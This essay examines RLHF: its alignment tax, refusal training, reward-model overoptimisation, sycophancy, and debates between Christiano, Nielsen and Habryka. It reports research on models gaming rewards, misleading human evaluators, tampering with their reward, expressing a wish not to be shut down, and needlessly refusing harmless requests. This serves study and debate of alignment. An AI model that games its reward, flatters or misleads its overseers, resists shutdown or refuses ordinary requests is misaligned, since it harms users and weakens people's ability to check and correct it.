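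RLHF did damage some abilities. On public tests, the first models did worse than GPT-3 at answering questions about a passage (the SQuAD and DROP datasets), choosing a sensible ending for a text (HellaSwag) and translating French into English. Ouyang and colleagues wanted to avoid this because it gives people a reason to use the unaligned model for those tasks. Their solution was to have the model keep practising its original task during RLHF. Training then maximises

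$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[R(x,y)\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi^{\text{RL}}(z)\big]$$

The first term is the average of the reward $R$ from the summarisation example, including the penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the second term, $z$ is a piece of text from the pretraining data, and $\pi^{\text{RL}}(z)$ is the probability the model being trained assigns to it. This term falls if the model becomes worse at predicting ordinary text. The number $\gamma$ sets the weight of the second term, and when it is zero the formula is plain RLHF.

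The losses shrank on every dataset, and labellers liked the resulting models about as much as before. The largest model overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still lagged behind it on DROP, SQuAD and translation. The researchers also tried increasing the drift penalty instead, but this significantly reduced the reward and never fully restored the scores on DROP and SQuAD.

The benefits mostly came from following instructions better. When asked to answer from a supplied text, the new models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. They produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked them to be respectful. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for toxic text they produced much more than GPT-3 did. This is alignment in the sense of doing what the user intends, which doesn't protect against users who intend harm.

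Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, aligning existing models was a better use of money than training larger ones. This is good news for alignment, and a company can also use the finding to make its product far more useful with less than 2% more computing.

### Anthropic and GPT-4

Anthropic had already reported a similar result with simpler methods. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) found that modest alignment measures helped more as models grew and did not harm the performance of large models.

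In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues tested RLHF on models with up to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers talked to a model that offered two replies at each turn. In some conversations they asked for help and picked the more helpful reply. In others they tried to provoke bad behaviour, such as advice on robbing a bank, and picked the more harmful reply so that the researchers could train against it.

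RLHF made small models much worse on a wide range of tests, a loss known as an "alignment tax". When the prompt contained no examples, models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better on standard language tests after RLHF, except on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. When the prompt contained a few examples, they did as well as before. RLHF also improved the programming of models that had already trained on code. Asked whether alignment training compromises the capabilities of large models, Bai and colleagues gave "an almost-categorical no", and they saw little reason to deploy a large model without it.

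The RLHF-trained model loses its lead over the raw model when the prompt includes a few examples of the sort of answer wanted. Much of the bonus therefore seems to come from better inferring what the user wants, rather than from new knowledge.

Bai and colleagues found a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance at judging the other, since a refusal can be safe but useless. Training on both produced models that were very helpful and much less harmful, and larger reward models performed better on the mixture. Models trained only to be helpful were far easier to provoke into harmful responses.

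OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that RLHF made almost no difference to GPT-4's exam results. On multiple-choice questions, the base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF-trained version 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that the model's exam abilities came mainly from pretraining.

But the training made GPT-4's confidence less reliable. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers to which it gives an 80% probability are right. On a set of test questions, GPT-4 was highly calibrated before the training and clearly worse after it. Safety researchers want good calibration because people who rely on an AI need to know when its answers are likely to be wrong. However, RLHF greatly improved GPT-4's scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods.

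Teaching GPT-4 which requests to refuse took extra work. An early version would not say where to find cheap cigarettes, because it treated them as a harmful product. During training, OpenAI used GPT-4 itself to check answers against written rules, and rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The released model was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content, and it would suggest where to buy cheap cigarettes. In Leike's terms, the extra training work was a development tax, and it reduced the performance tax of refusing harmless requests.

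All these figures come from companies measuring their own models, but they are still good evidence that, by 2023, RLHF did little harm to a large model's general ability.

### The safety tax on reasoning models

Academic researchers have found more persistent losses in performance. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier study by Lin and colleagues, who found that RLHF made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering, much as OpenAI had found with InstructGPT. The best remedy Lin's team tested was model merging, which combines the parameters of different models. It reduced the losses but did not remove them.

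Since then, much of this research has moved to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, five times over on 1,000 safety examples. They tried two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs harmful questions with a short fixed thought and a refusal, while SafeChain contains long chains of reasoning. They then tested the model on three sets of maths and science questions and on 1,000 harmful questions it had not seen.

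| Stage of training | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After adding DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After adding SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training made the model much better at the tests and much more likely to answer harmful questions. DirectRefusal nearly eliminated the harmful answers but lowered accuracy by 31 percentage points, to below its level before reasoning training. SafeChain removed about half of the harmful answers and lowered accuracy by 7 points.

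Results varied between models. After training on SafeChain, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model lost just one point on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, but the share of its answers that were harmful fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third model, LIMO32B, lost eight points and became no safer.

These taxes are large, but they are weak evidence about RLHF because Huang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on a small, narrow dataset. Unlike OpenAI, which had mixed in pretraining text to preserve old skills, they did not mix in reasoning problems. Some of their harmful questions were also mild, such as a request for the F-word in Spanish.

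*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning on maths lowered models' average score on six tests unrelated to maths by 4–8 points, while reinforcement learning on maths left it essentially unchanged. This suggests that imitation may do more damage to a model's other abilities than learning from rewards. It does not show that RLHF does no such damage, because the training did not use human preferences.

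*SAVeR²* (2026) proposes using reinforcement learning for safety training too. It defines the safety tax on reasoning in a way that amounts to

$$T = \max\big(0,\; \mathcal{J}_r(\theta_0) - \mathcal{J}_r(\theta)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{J}_r$ is reasoning performance, $\theta_0$ is the model before safety training, and $\theta$ is the model after it. On the averages in the table, the tax is 30.9 points for DirectRefusal and 7.1 for SafeChain. The proposed method first fine-tunes a model to think about safety, then selects training problems of moderate difficulty, and finally uses reinforcement learning with several rewards that a program can check.

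Other researchers have tried to protect reasoning more directly. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning while safety training changes the rest. It also describes research that found a better trade-off when the safety examples contained shorter reasoning.

RLHF made helpful models cheap to build. But researchers were still working on refusal training in 2026, which suggests that teaching a model to refuse still made it less capable, at least in open models of moderate size.

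### When the aligned model is the better product

RLHF seems to have made large models more useful overall. Customers preferred the aligned model, so a company had reason to use RLHF even if it cared nothing about safety. If RLHF had made models slightly worse, its defenders could have said that careful companies gave up a little usefulness and the public got safer AI.

The same measurement therefore supports both sides. People's preference for a model with 1.3 billion parameters over one more than a hundred times larger suggests that alignment is very cheap, but also that alignment researchers have made AI much easier to sell. Safety researchers also have less need to promote a method that pays for itself.

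*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a forum post of September 2024, argues that safety researchers should look for techniques like this. It assumes that the incentives to build more powerful AI are too strong to escape, so a safety technique will spread most easily if it also makes AI more capable. Ideally, a technique would eliminate the risk of extinction and improve AI so much that anyone trying to build human-level AI would have to use it.

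The post uses RLHF, which made the outputs of leading models less toxic and dangerous, as an early and imperfect example. The main AI companies all adopted it, probably because they needed it to compete. The post also reports a survey of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70% disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that might also advance AI capabilities. This shows that the view is common in the field, but the respondents do that kind of work for a living.

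The post's argument is more cautious than its title suggests. The post concedes that RLHF probably will not scale and that some choices will still trade performance against alignment. It also warns that developers could present ordinary capability improvements as safety work.

One reader objected to comparing RLHF models with raw ones. The reader expected a model to be more capable if labellers rewarded only helpfulness, since users often complain about refusals. This is a good objection, because a careless company would use RLHF to make a model that does whatever customers ask rather than sell a raw one. A model that refuses dangerous requests is probably less capable than that one, and Bai and colleagues' models trained only for helpfulness show that a company could build it.

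Another reader pointed out that "alignment tax" can mean either the average effect of alignment work on how useful AI is, or how much harder it is to build a friendly world-transforming AI than a dangerous one. Alignment work can make AI more useful on average even if friendly AI remains harder to build. Someone defending the post accepted this in a reply. The measurements of InstructGPT, Anthropic's models and GPT-4 all concern usefulness, so they do not show that a safe superhuman system will be easy to build.

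### Nielsen's objection

In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), Michael Nielsen called practical alignment work "extremely accelerationist". He argued that it makes AI more attractive to customers, investors and governments, and easier for other companies to build on. If ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, an earlier Microsoft chatbot that people could easily provoke into terrible behaviour, he thought newspapers would still be mentioning AI in minor stories on inside pages.

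He also compared these techniques to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb explodes. Nobody would build bombs that went off at random, so reliable control is part of what makes a nuclear arsenal possible. He admired the honesty of Christiano's defence, but thought Christiano had only partly faced up to how much the research would speed up dangerous AI.

Nielsen said he was torn, and he did not conclude that everyone should stop. He thought practical work might be the only way to learn how to build safe systems, and that researchers make progress more easily when they can test their ideas on real ones.

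Nielsen takes a harder line in his later essay, *ASI existential risk* (2025), where he describes most technical alignment work as "market-supplied safety". Companies pay for it because customers, governments and the media want AI to behave acceptably. They have much less reason to pay for other kinds of safety, such as stopping dangerous technologies from spreading. His example is RLHF's role in the launch of ChatGPT. He believes that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he says he desperately hopes he is wrong.

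His deeper objection is that controlling AI doesn't make people safe from what it makes possible. If a company builds a superhuman system that reliably does what the company wants, other people will eventually learn to build one too, and some will want help with weapons. They may use the same alignment techniques to make their systems obey them. InstructGPT is a small example, since the training that made it more respectful when asked also made it more toxic when asked.

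People can also remove safety training. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that for a few hundred dollars he could retrain an openly available model to give much more help with making pandemic agents. A company can make this harder by keeping its model's parameters secret. Nielsen answers that the ideas will spread and computing will get cheaper, so small groups will later be able to build what only large companies can build today.

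If companies have such strong reasons to buy this kind of safety, they would probably have paid for it even if the early researchers had not worked on it, so he can blame less of the acceleration on those researchers. His argument is still a good reason for people worried about AI to work on safety that companies will not fund.

### What carries over to dangerous systems?

The value of a low tax depends on what the main danger is and whether RLHF helps with it. If the main danger is that developers will lose control of their systems, and RLHF or something built on it can prevent that, a low tax is very valuable, because even a company that cared only about sales would have a reason to use the method that kept its systems under control. A few careful companies could not prevent the danger by accepting a high tax themselves, because careless competitors would still build dangerous systems.

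If RLHF's kind of alignment does not carry over, the low alignment tax matters much less. Companies get a model that is pleasant, useful and usually unwilling to help with crimes, which reduces some harms today, but not one that would stay loyal once it was strong enough to resist correction. Measurements of preferences, exam scores and refusals do not test for that loyalty. The speed-up, however large, would still have happened.

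Nielsen's objection holds even if RLHF carries over to superhuman systems. He thinks people with obedient superhuman systems could still cause a catastrophe, so his case depends on how easy mass destruction would become and whether governments could adapt in time. A reader who thinks governments will adapt, or that loss of control is by far the greater risk, can accept everything he says about ChatGPT and still consider a low alignment tax worth having.

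Leike has to assume less about RLHF itself, since he expects developers to replace it. OpenAI gained data, software and experience from it, and some of that should also make later methods cheaper. But developers who use scalable oversight will have to pay for AI assistants and for checks on them, and customers may not notice any improvement. If later methods turn out to be expensive, companies will again have a reason to skip them, and by then the systems will be more dangerous.

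## Does it hide failures or bring them to light?

A low alignment tax matters little if RLHF mainly teaches models to look aligned. Critics who suspect it does argue that because people reward what looks good to them, training may remove behaviour that looks bad and leave behaviour that is bad but looks fine. They add that a company whose model no longer misbehaves in obvious ways may feel safe and put off deeper repairs.

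Invented references are a simple example of bad behaviour that looks fine. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that an answer with invented sources looks like one with real sources until somebody checks, and people who collect preference data skip that check because it is expensive. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) classify this kind of problem as fundamental, meaning that a complete solution would no longer be RLHF. The reward model learns what people approve of, so a language model can score well by exploiting any difference between that and what is good. Giving people more time doesn't remove the difference. In OpenAI's critiques project, people checking summaries missed over half of the critical errors even with no time limit.

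In *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (2024), Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues worry more that failures are not repaired. They criticise an Anthropic method, in which an AI replaces the human judge, for asking which of two answers is less harmful. They say this settles for the lesser harm when developers should be looking for the causes of harm. The formula for training a reward model partly supports them, because it uses only the difference between the two answers' scores. When both answers are bad, it still trains the model to favour one.

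### Christiano's replies

Christiano agrees that RLHF can produce models that avoid bad-looking behaviour but still do bad things that look fine. He denies that this makes the problems harder to study, because researchers can still train models without RLHF. He argues that they can also train a model with a deliberately weak judge and have a stronger judge check the results. Any work that the weak judge approves and the stronger one rejects is an example of a model misleading its judge.

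He also thinks RLHF makes it much easier to produce realistic examples of a capable system fooling its supervisors. Few of a raw language model's faults resemble this, but training a model to win approval pushes it toward that behavior. He adds that without RLHF, developers would have many other hacks to try first.

He responds to the concern about false security by arguing that visible problems rarely push people into deep repairs, and he calls the critics' contrary view unreasonably optimistic. If developers ran into a problem that RLHF could fix, he argues, they would use RLHF a little later, when it would be easier, or find a cruder patch. OpenAI's work on GPT-4 fits his description. When an early version refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes, the company added more rewards to the same training.

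But critics can also use his reply to argue that if companies fix only the faults they can see, a method that makes faults less visible will leave more of them unfixed.

Christiano wants researchers to build small, contained examples of the failures that might eventually prove catastrophic. A reader objected that this could also speed up AI. For example, an agent might discover how to attack the program that scores it only after researchers start rewarding it for exploring, and they would then also have shown that rewarding exploration makes agents more capable. Christiano answered that researchers mainly need to recreate the motive to misbehave, by putting a weak system in a situation where misbehaviour is rewarded. He expects weak systems that overpower weak judges to be similar enough to strong systems that overpower strong judges that researchers can learn a lot from them.

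### Pushing a reward model too far

RLHF can fail when the reward model mispredicts what human judges prefer, or when the judges themselves are mistaken. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens in the first case in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

Human labels would have cost too much for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead of people. This "gold" model labelled the better answer in 100,000 pairs. They used most of those labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised a language model's answers to score highly on one of the smaller models and also recorded the gold model's scores.

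The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas describe the gold score:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The first is for best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. The second is for reinforcement learning. In both, $d$ measures how far the process has moved from the starting model. It is the square root of the KL divergence, which is the average value of the logarithm in the drift penalty described earlier. The number $\alpha$ sets the early gains and $\beta$ sets how quickly they turn into losses. Both numbers depend on the method and the reward model.

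For best-of-$n$ sampling, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, picking the best of 6 answers gives a gold score of about 0.74. Picking the best of 150 raises it to its peak of 1.0. Picking the best of 22,000 lowers it to 0.75, so almost all the extra searching has found answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes. With real values, the formula made good predictions. Gao and colleagues chose it using data for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000.

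Larger reward models and more data reduced the problem, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. The drift penalty did no more for the gold score than stopping the training early, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. They calculated that collecting fresh judgements in $k$ rounds should add $\beta d \log k$ to the gold score, if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant and the distances from the rounds can be added together. That agrees with the 2017 Pong experiment, in which an agent learned an endless volley when all its feedback came at the beginning.

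RLHF causes this failure, and researchers could find it only by using RLHF. But removing the reward model does not prevent it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites Rafailov and colleagues, who found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences.

This is only weak evidence that RLHF hides anything. The gold model stands in for a person, and its scores fell, so a developer who kept asking people to rate the outputs would find the problem. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study what happens when the judge is wrong. Their example of such an error is a robotic hand, from OpenAI's presentation of the 2017 work, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball. Casper and colleagues explain that the labellers saw a flat picture of a three-dimensional scene, so they could not tell a real grasp from the hand moving between the viewer and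 the ball.

The robotic hand is a small example of the covering-up problem, since human feedback caused the failure. It also supports Christiano's case, because his team's early work made the failure easy to show to other people. But the researchers could check where the hand really was by turning the camera, and there is no check that simple for a chatbot's legal advice.

### Flattery

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises the main evidence, from Sharma and colleagues, who found that sycophancy is a general property of RLHF-trained models. In Anthropic's comparison data, people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and optimising for a reward model sometimes sacrificed truth for agreement. Later researchers found models that complied with illogical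 medical requests up to 100% of the time, and models that backed whichever side's perspective the user presented in a moral conflict.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives conditions under which biased preferences skew the reward and then change the model's behaviour. A made-up example shows how a small bias can grow. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one agrees with the user, and labellers choose that one 55% of the time. The reward model then scores the agreeable answer higher by $\log(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.2. Suppose the starting model gives each answer half the time, and the drift penalty has a weight of 0.1, as in the summarisation example. Training reaches its optimum when the extra penalty on the agreeable answer cancels its extra reward. At that point, the answer is $e^{0.2/0.1}$, or about 7.4, times as likely as the other, so the model agrees with the user 88%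 of the time.

RLHF is not the only cause of sycophancy. Casper and colleagues noted in 2023 that it also occurs in pretrained models and can worsen as the models get larger. They said RLHF had not solved it and sometimes amplified it, but that nobody yet knew how much of it RLHF caused.

RLHF helped researchers explain sycophancy because it leaves a record of which answers people preferred. Sharma and colleagues could use that record to trace some of the sycophancy to human choices. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) also cites a study by Wei and colleagues in which training on simple synthetic data made models less sycophantic. Finding the causes of a failure and then reducing it is roughly the process Christiano hoped for.

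Companies have not always caught this failure before release. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because the updated model was so flattering that it was unreliable. Given what Sharma and colleagues found, training on people's approval is the most likely cause.

The episode supports the complaint about false security, since OpenAI released the update years after researchers had begun to write about sycophancy. It is poor evidence that RLHF hides failures for long, because this failure was blatant enough that the company reversed its decision. A slightly less flattering model might have stayed in use. RLHF probably caused this failure, but the company acted only after a release, not because of a careful experiment with weak judges.

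### Did RLHF teach models to mislead people?

Flattery is fairly easy to see once someone looks for it. RLHF would do much more harm if it made ordinary mistakes harder to find. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens by asking people to check a model's work from before and after RLHF.

In one task, a language model with 7 billion parameters read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and wrote an argument for its choice. The researchers recruited 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, and gave them three minutes to decide which answer was right. They tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, made without a time limit, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on which of two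 chatbots gave the better reply.

In the other task, a model wrote programs, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether each was correct. The researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model for this task. They had seen that people usually test a program on a few simple inputs, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available.

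| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved of the trained models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the models barely became more accurate. In one of the reading experiments, the evaluators did worse than random guessing.

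Wen and colleagues also looked at how the models misled people. Both the original and the trained reading models made up evidence, but the trained model's was more convincing and its arguments were more consistent. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the original model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and still made more mistakes.

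As a check, the researchers trained models to be correct instead of to maximize a flawed reward. These models became more accurate and misled people much less often when they were wrong, so the problem seemed to be the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The results, which would show RLHF both causing the failure and letting researchers measure it, may not be sound. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain a significant part of the findings. The bugs made the training unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking. When the reviewers fixed the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims.

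Chandna and colleagues agree that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They say this is clear in theory and has already happened in commercial systems. They corrected only one experiment, so the others are now doubtful but not disproved. Even without any bugs, the programming experiment would be weaker evidence about RLHF than the original paper's title suggests, because the reward came from automatic tests rather than a model of human preferences. The figures in the table are not reliable estimates of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people.

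Nor do they show deception in the stricter sense, in which a model distinguishes what it believes from what it reports.

### Failures made on purpose, and failures that spread

A drawback of Christiano's suggestion to train with a weak judge is that failures researchers create on purpose may differ from those that arise by accident. Wen and colleagues, who raised this problem, tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs when it saw a trigger, but it did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' own model.

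That result comes from the same disputed training. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* argues that such a failure shows only that a detector built for one task does not transfer to another. The model may still contain a detectable signal.

Researchers have nevertheless learned something about how misbehaviour spreads by causing failures deliberately. Denison and colleagues gave a model rewards designed to be easy to exploit, beginning with mild misbehaviour such as flattery. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* reports that what the model learned carried over to tampering with its own reward. Human feedback neither caused nor revealed this failure, but the researchers followed Christiano's recommendation by building a weak source of reward to see what a model would learn from it.

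*Emergent misalignment* occurs when a model learns one narrow kind of misbehaviour and then misbehaves in unrelated situations. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tests whether training a model on made-up documents that change its view of reward hacking protects against emergent misalignment from it. The researchers asked models whether outputs that had exploited the reward were examples of good AI behaviour, and whether their creators would be proud of them. They also presented the same outputs as another model's work. Even then, the model trained on the documents rated the hacks more favourably, but the documents did not stop the misbehaviour from spreading.

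If learning to exploit a reward changes how a model behaves elsewhere, developers cannot safely ignore even small hacks that seem harmless. This danger also exists outside RLHF, since a model can exploit an automatic test of its code. But it weakens the case for patching visible faults one at a time, which is what Christiano expects developers to do.

His claim that researchers can still study models that haven't been through RLHF also depends on who the researchers are. Staff at an AI company can compare versions of a model before and after each stage of training. Outsiders often have to use whatever the company offers, and may not know how it was trained. These limits led to mistakes in a dispute about RLHF's side effects.

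### Would imitation be safer?

Some alignment researchers think RLHF is less safe than other ways of getting useful work from a language model. One alternative is to train it to imitate good examples. Another is *conditioning*, which leaves the pretrained model unchanged and gives it a prompt, such as the opening of a careful research paper, that makes the desired text likely.

A commenter on Christiano's post argued for conditioning. A pretrained model has learned to predict text from the real world, so its output should mostly resemble text that could appear there. RLHF changes those predictions in ways nobody fully understands. If developers make insults less likely, for example, they may also change other behaviour that happens to be linked to insults inside the model. The commenter also worried that RLHF pushes models towards personas that pursue goals, and that such personas tend to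 try to preserve themselves.

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, an Anthropic paper that came up in the discussion, found that RLHF-trained models expressed a stronger desire not to be shut down. Another commenter pointed out that the paper had found much the same behaviour in large models without RLHF.

A third commenter doubted that the alternatives would avoid agent-like personas. Suppose developers label a model's best outputs "GOOD", train it on the labelled text and then ask for more text with that label. The best outputs will probably already read as if a purposeful writer had produced them, so the model will still learn to imitate one. The commenter also doubted that prompting alone could produce an equally useful assistant, and saw no reason to think such an assistant would have a less agent-like persona than one produced by RLHF.

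Christiano said that almost all the differences the critics described also come from supervised fine-tuning. He could not see what safety a model loses when it predicts human demonstrators instead of internet text, and said the idea felt like "magical thinking". He thinks imitating demonstrations in a laboratory is far less dangerous than some kinds of conditioning, such as asking a model to continue a text by a future superhuman AI or to name the action that would lead to a particular result.

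He did accept one version of the worry, that a model trained with RLHF will probably try to produce whatever people rate highly. In an extreme case, that could include text that gets a good rating by driving them insane.

In another thread, a critic gave an example of how reward training might differ from imitation. If people playing a game always make the same poor move without noticing, a model that imitates them will make it too, while a model trained to win will eventually find a better one. A defender of RLHF agreed, but said that a pretrained model could also choose the better move if told in its prompt that the player had won with that move. The defender also accepted that RLHF will eventually produce systems that outperform people and try to manipulate their raters.

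The most important difference between the methods seems to be how persuasive a model can become. Training a model to imitate people does little to make it more persuasive than they are. RLHF has no such limit, because it rewards whatever wins the judge's approval. The difference is probably small while models are less capable than their judges, but it could become large later.

The evidence about *mode collapse* is less helpful to the critics. Mode collapse occurs when a model puts so much probability on a few answers that it gives nearly the same one every time. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, whose original title named RLHF as the cause, described this in OpenAI's text-davinci-002. The author later added a correction because credible sources said OpenAI had not used RLHF on that model. OpenAI had used supervised fine-tuning on human-written examples and on model outputs that labellers had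 given top marks.

This was an easy mistake to make because OpenAI had been unclear about how it trained the model. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* then compared several models and found more collapse in text-davinci-002 than in models trained with RLHF, some of which gave more varied outputs than the raw models. But to one commenter on that follow-up post who had used OpenAI's models, text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, seemed less varied than text-davinci-002, and both seemed less varied than the original. That is one person's impression of samples, but the post's experiments were also early.

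Christiano agreed that fine-tuned models lose variety, and that raising the randomness of their outputs does not restore it. He said the loss was intentional. Someone who wants a correct answer usually has no use for ten different ones. The loss could still matter for safety if a model's confidence also becomes a less reliable guide to its accuracy, as GPT-4's did to some extent after fine-tuning.

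He thinks RLHF is probably no more dangerous than the alternatives when the models compared are equally useful. That condition matters because a less capable model will often look safer just by being able to do less. He is uncertain about the comparison, suspects the differences are small, and thinks experiments will have to settle the question.

Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with best-of-$n$ sampling, which does not change the language model. Both methods led to worse answers when pushed too far. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point, but reached a higher gold score before the decline began. At least for this failure, the trouble came from choosing answers with a flawed score, and leaving the model's parameters alone did not prevent it. The experiment measured only the quality of answers, so it does not show which method would be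 safer in a system that could do serious harm.

If RLHF does carry special risks, Christiano thinks people are far more likely to avoid them by understanding the method than by hoping that nobody uses it. He considers it unrealistic to rely on nobody else thinking of the method.

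## Would others have built it anyway?

If someone else was bound to build RLHF, its originators caused less of the harm critics blame them for. They also did less of the good they claim, because later research that needed RLHF would still have had it after a delay. The length of the delay matters more than whether the method was inevitable.

People who say that others would have built it can mean three different things:

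- Somebody would have trained language models on human preferences *eventually*.
- Somebody would have done it *soon*.
- If nobody had, developers would have found *something else* that made their models about as useful.

### What Christiano claims

Christiano is most certain that RLHF would have come eventually. In the comments on his 2023 post, he wrote that it was "definitely going to be done sooner or later" and that he had never thought otherwise. When a reader suggested that without RLHF, developers could have kept using models that only predict text, Christiano answered that it was never remotely plausible that nobody would think of using reinforcement learning on language models. He based this partly on conversations with people at OpenAI before he began the work.

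He says his team built RLHF before it was a big deal commercially, and that other people would have built it "later when it mattered", though he does not give a date. He argues that as models improve, RLHF becomes more important to companies, so it becomes more certain that one of them would develop it.

He thinks that if developers had not adopted RLHF, they would still have tried it and most likely found that cruder methods worked just as well. He says his team also discussed at the time whether a later, more capable model might predict human judgements so well that developers would not need to collect new ones.

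Christiano's main example is John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT at OpenAI. Christiano says that Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning, moved to language models because of GPT-3's success and would have made that move without RLHF. He thinks Schulman would pretty obviously have built RLHF or something equally good.

Schulman's own account supports the part about his move. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *John Schulman*, he says GPT-2 had not fully convinced him, but after GPT-3 he and his team got together to see what they could do with language models. He had worked on reinforcement learning algorithms since graduate school and was the lead author of PPO, the algorithm Stiennon and colleagues used in their summarisation work, so he already had much of the expertise he would have needed.

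Schulman clearly wanted to build a chatbot, but the interview is less helpful about how long he would have taken without OpenAI's earlier work on RLHF. The company had been practising RLHF on language models since 2018. Schulman's team started with WebGPT, a system that answered questions with the help of a web browser, and decided that the next version should hold a conversation. Meanwhile, OpenAI's main reinforcement learning effort was its instruction-following models, the line of work that Christiano's old team had started. Schulman told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 used that whole set of tools, and that his team ended up mixing the instruction data with its own chat data.

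### Habryka's replies

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued with Christiano in the comments on the post. He pointed out that when ChatGPT came out, no other laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF pipeline. He did not count Anthropic, because many of its staff came from OpenAI. He thought that if RLHF was so obviously going to happen, somebody else should have started during what he took to be the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The gap was almost two and a half years, which strengthens his point.

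Christiano replied that the underlying models had improved significantly between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and that OpenAI had introduced its InstructGPT training in that time. Because RLHF is more useful on a better model, this shortens the period in which other companies were missing an obvious opportunity. It does not explain why Google and Meta, which had their own large models, did not use RLHF.

Habryka was also unimpressed by the example of Schulman, because he thought Schulman himself cared about safety. His best guess was that Schulman would not have worked on RLHF if somebody had argued forcefully that it was removing an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano doubted this, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

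Later events give each of them some support. Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic in August 2024, saying that he wanted to focus more on alignment, so Habryka was right that alignment mattered to him. But by then Schulman had spent more than a year and a half improving ChatGPT after its release, when it was clearly making AI easier to sell, so it seems unlikely that the argument would have stopped him in 2021. Habryka's better point is that Schulman is a poor test case. Habryka said that an RLHF team at another organisation, outside the influence of Christiano and his colleagues, would have persuaded him more.

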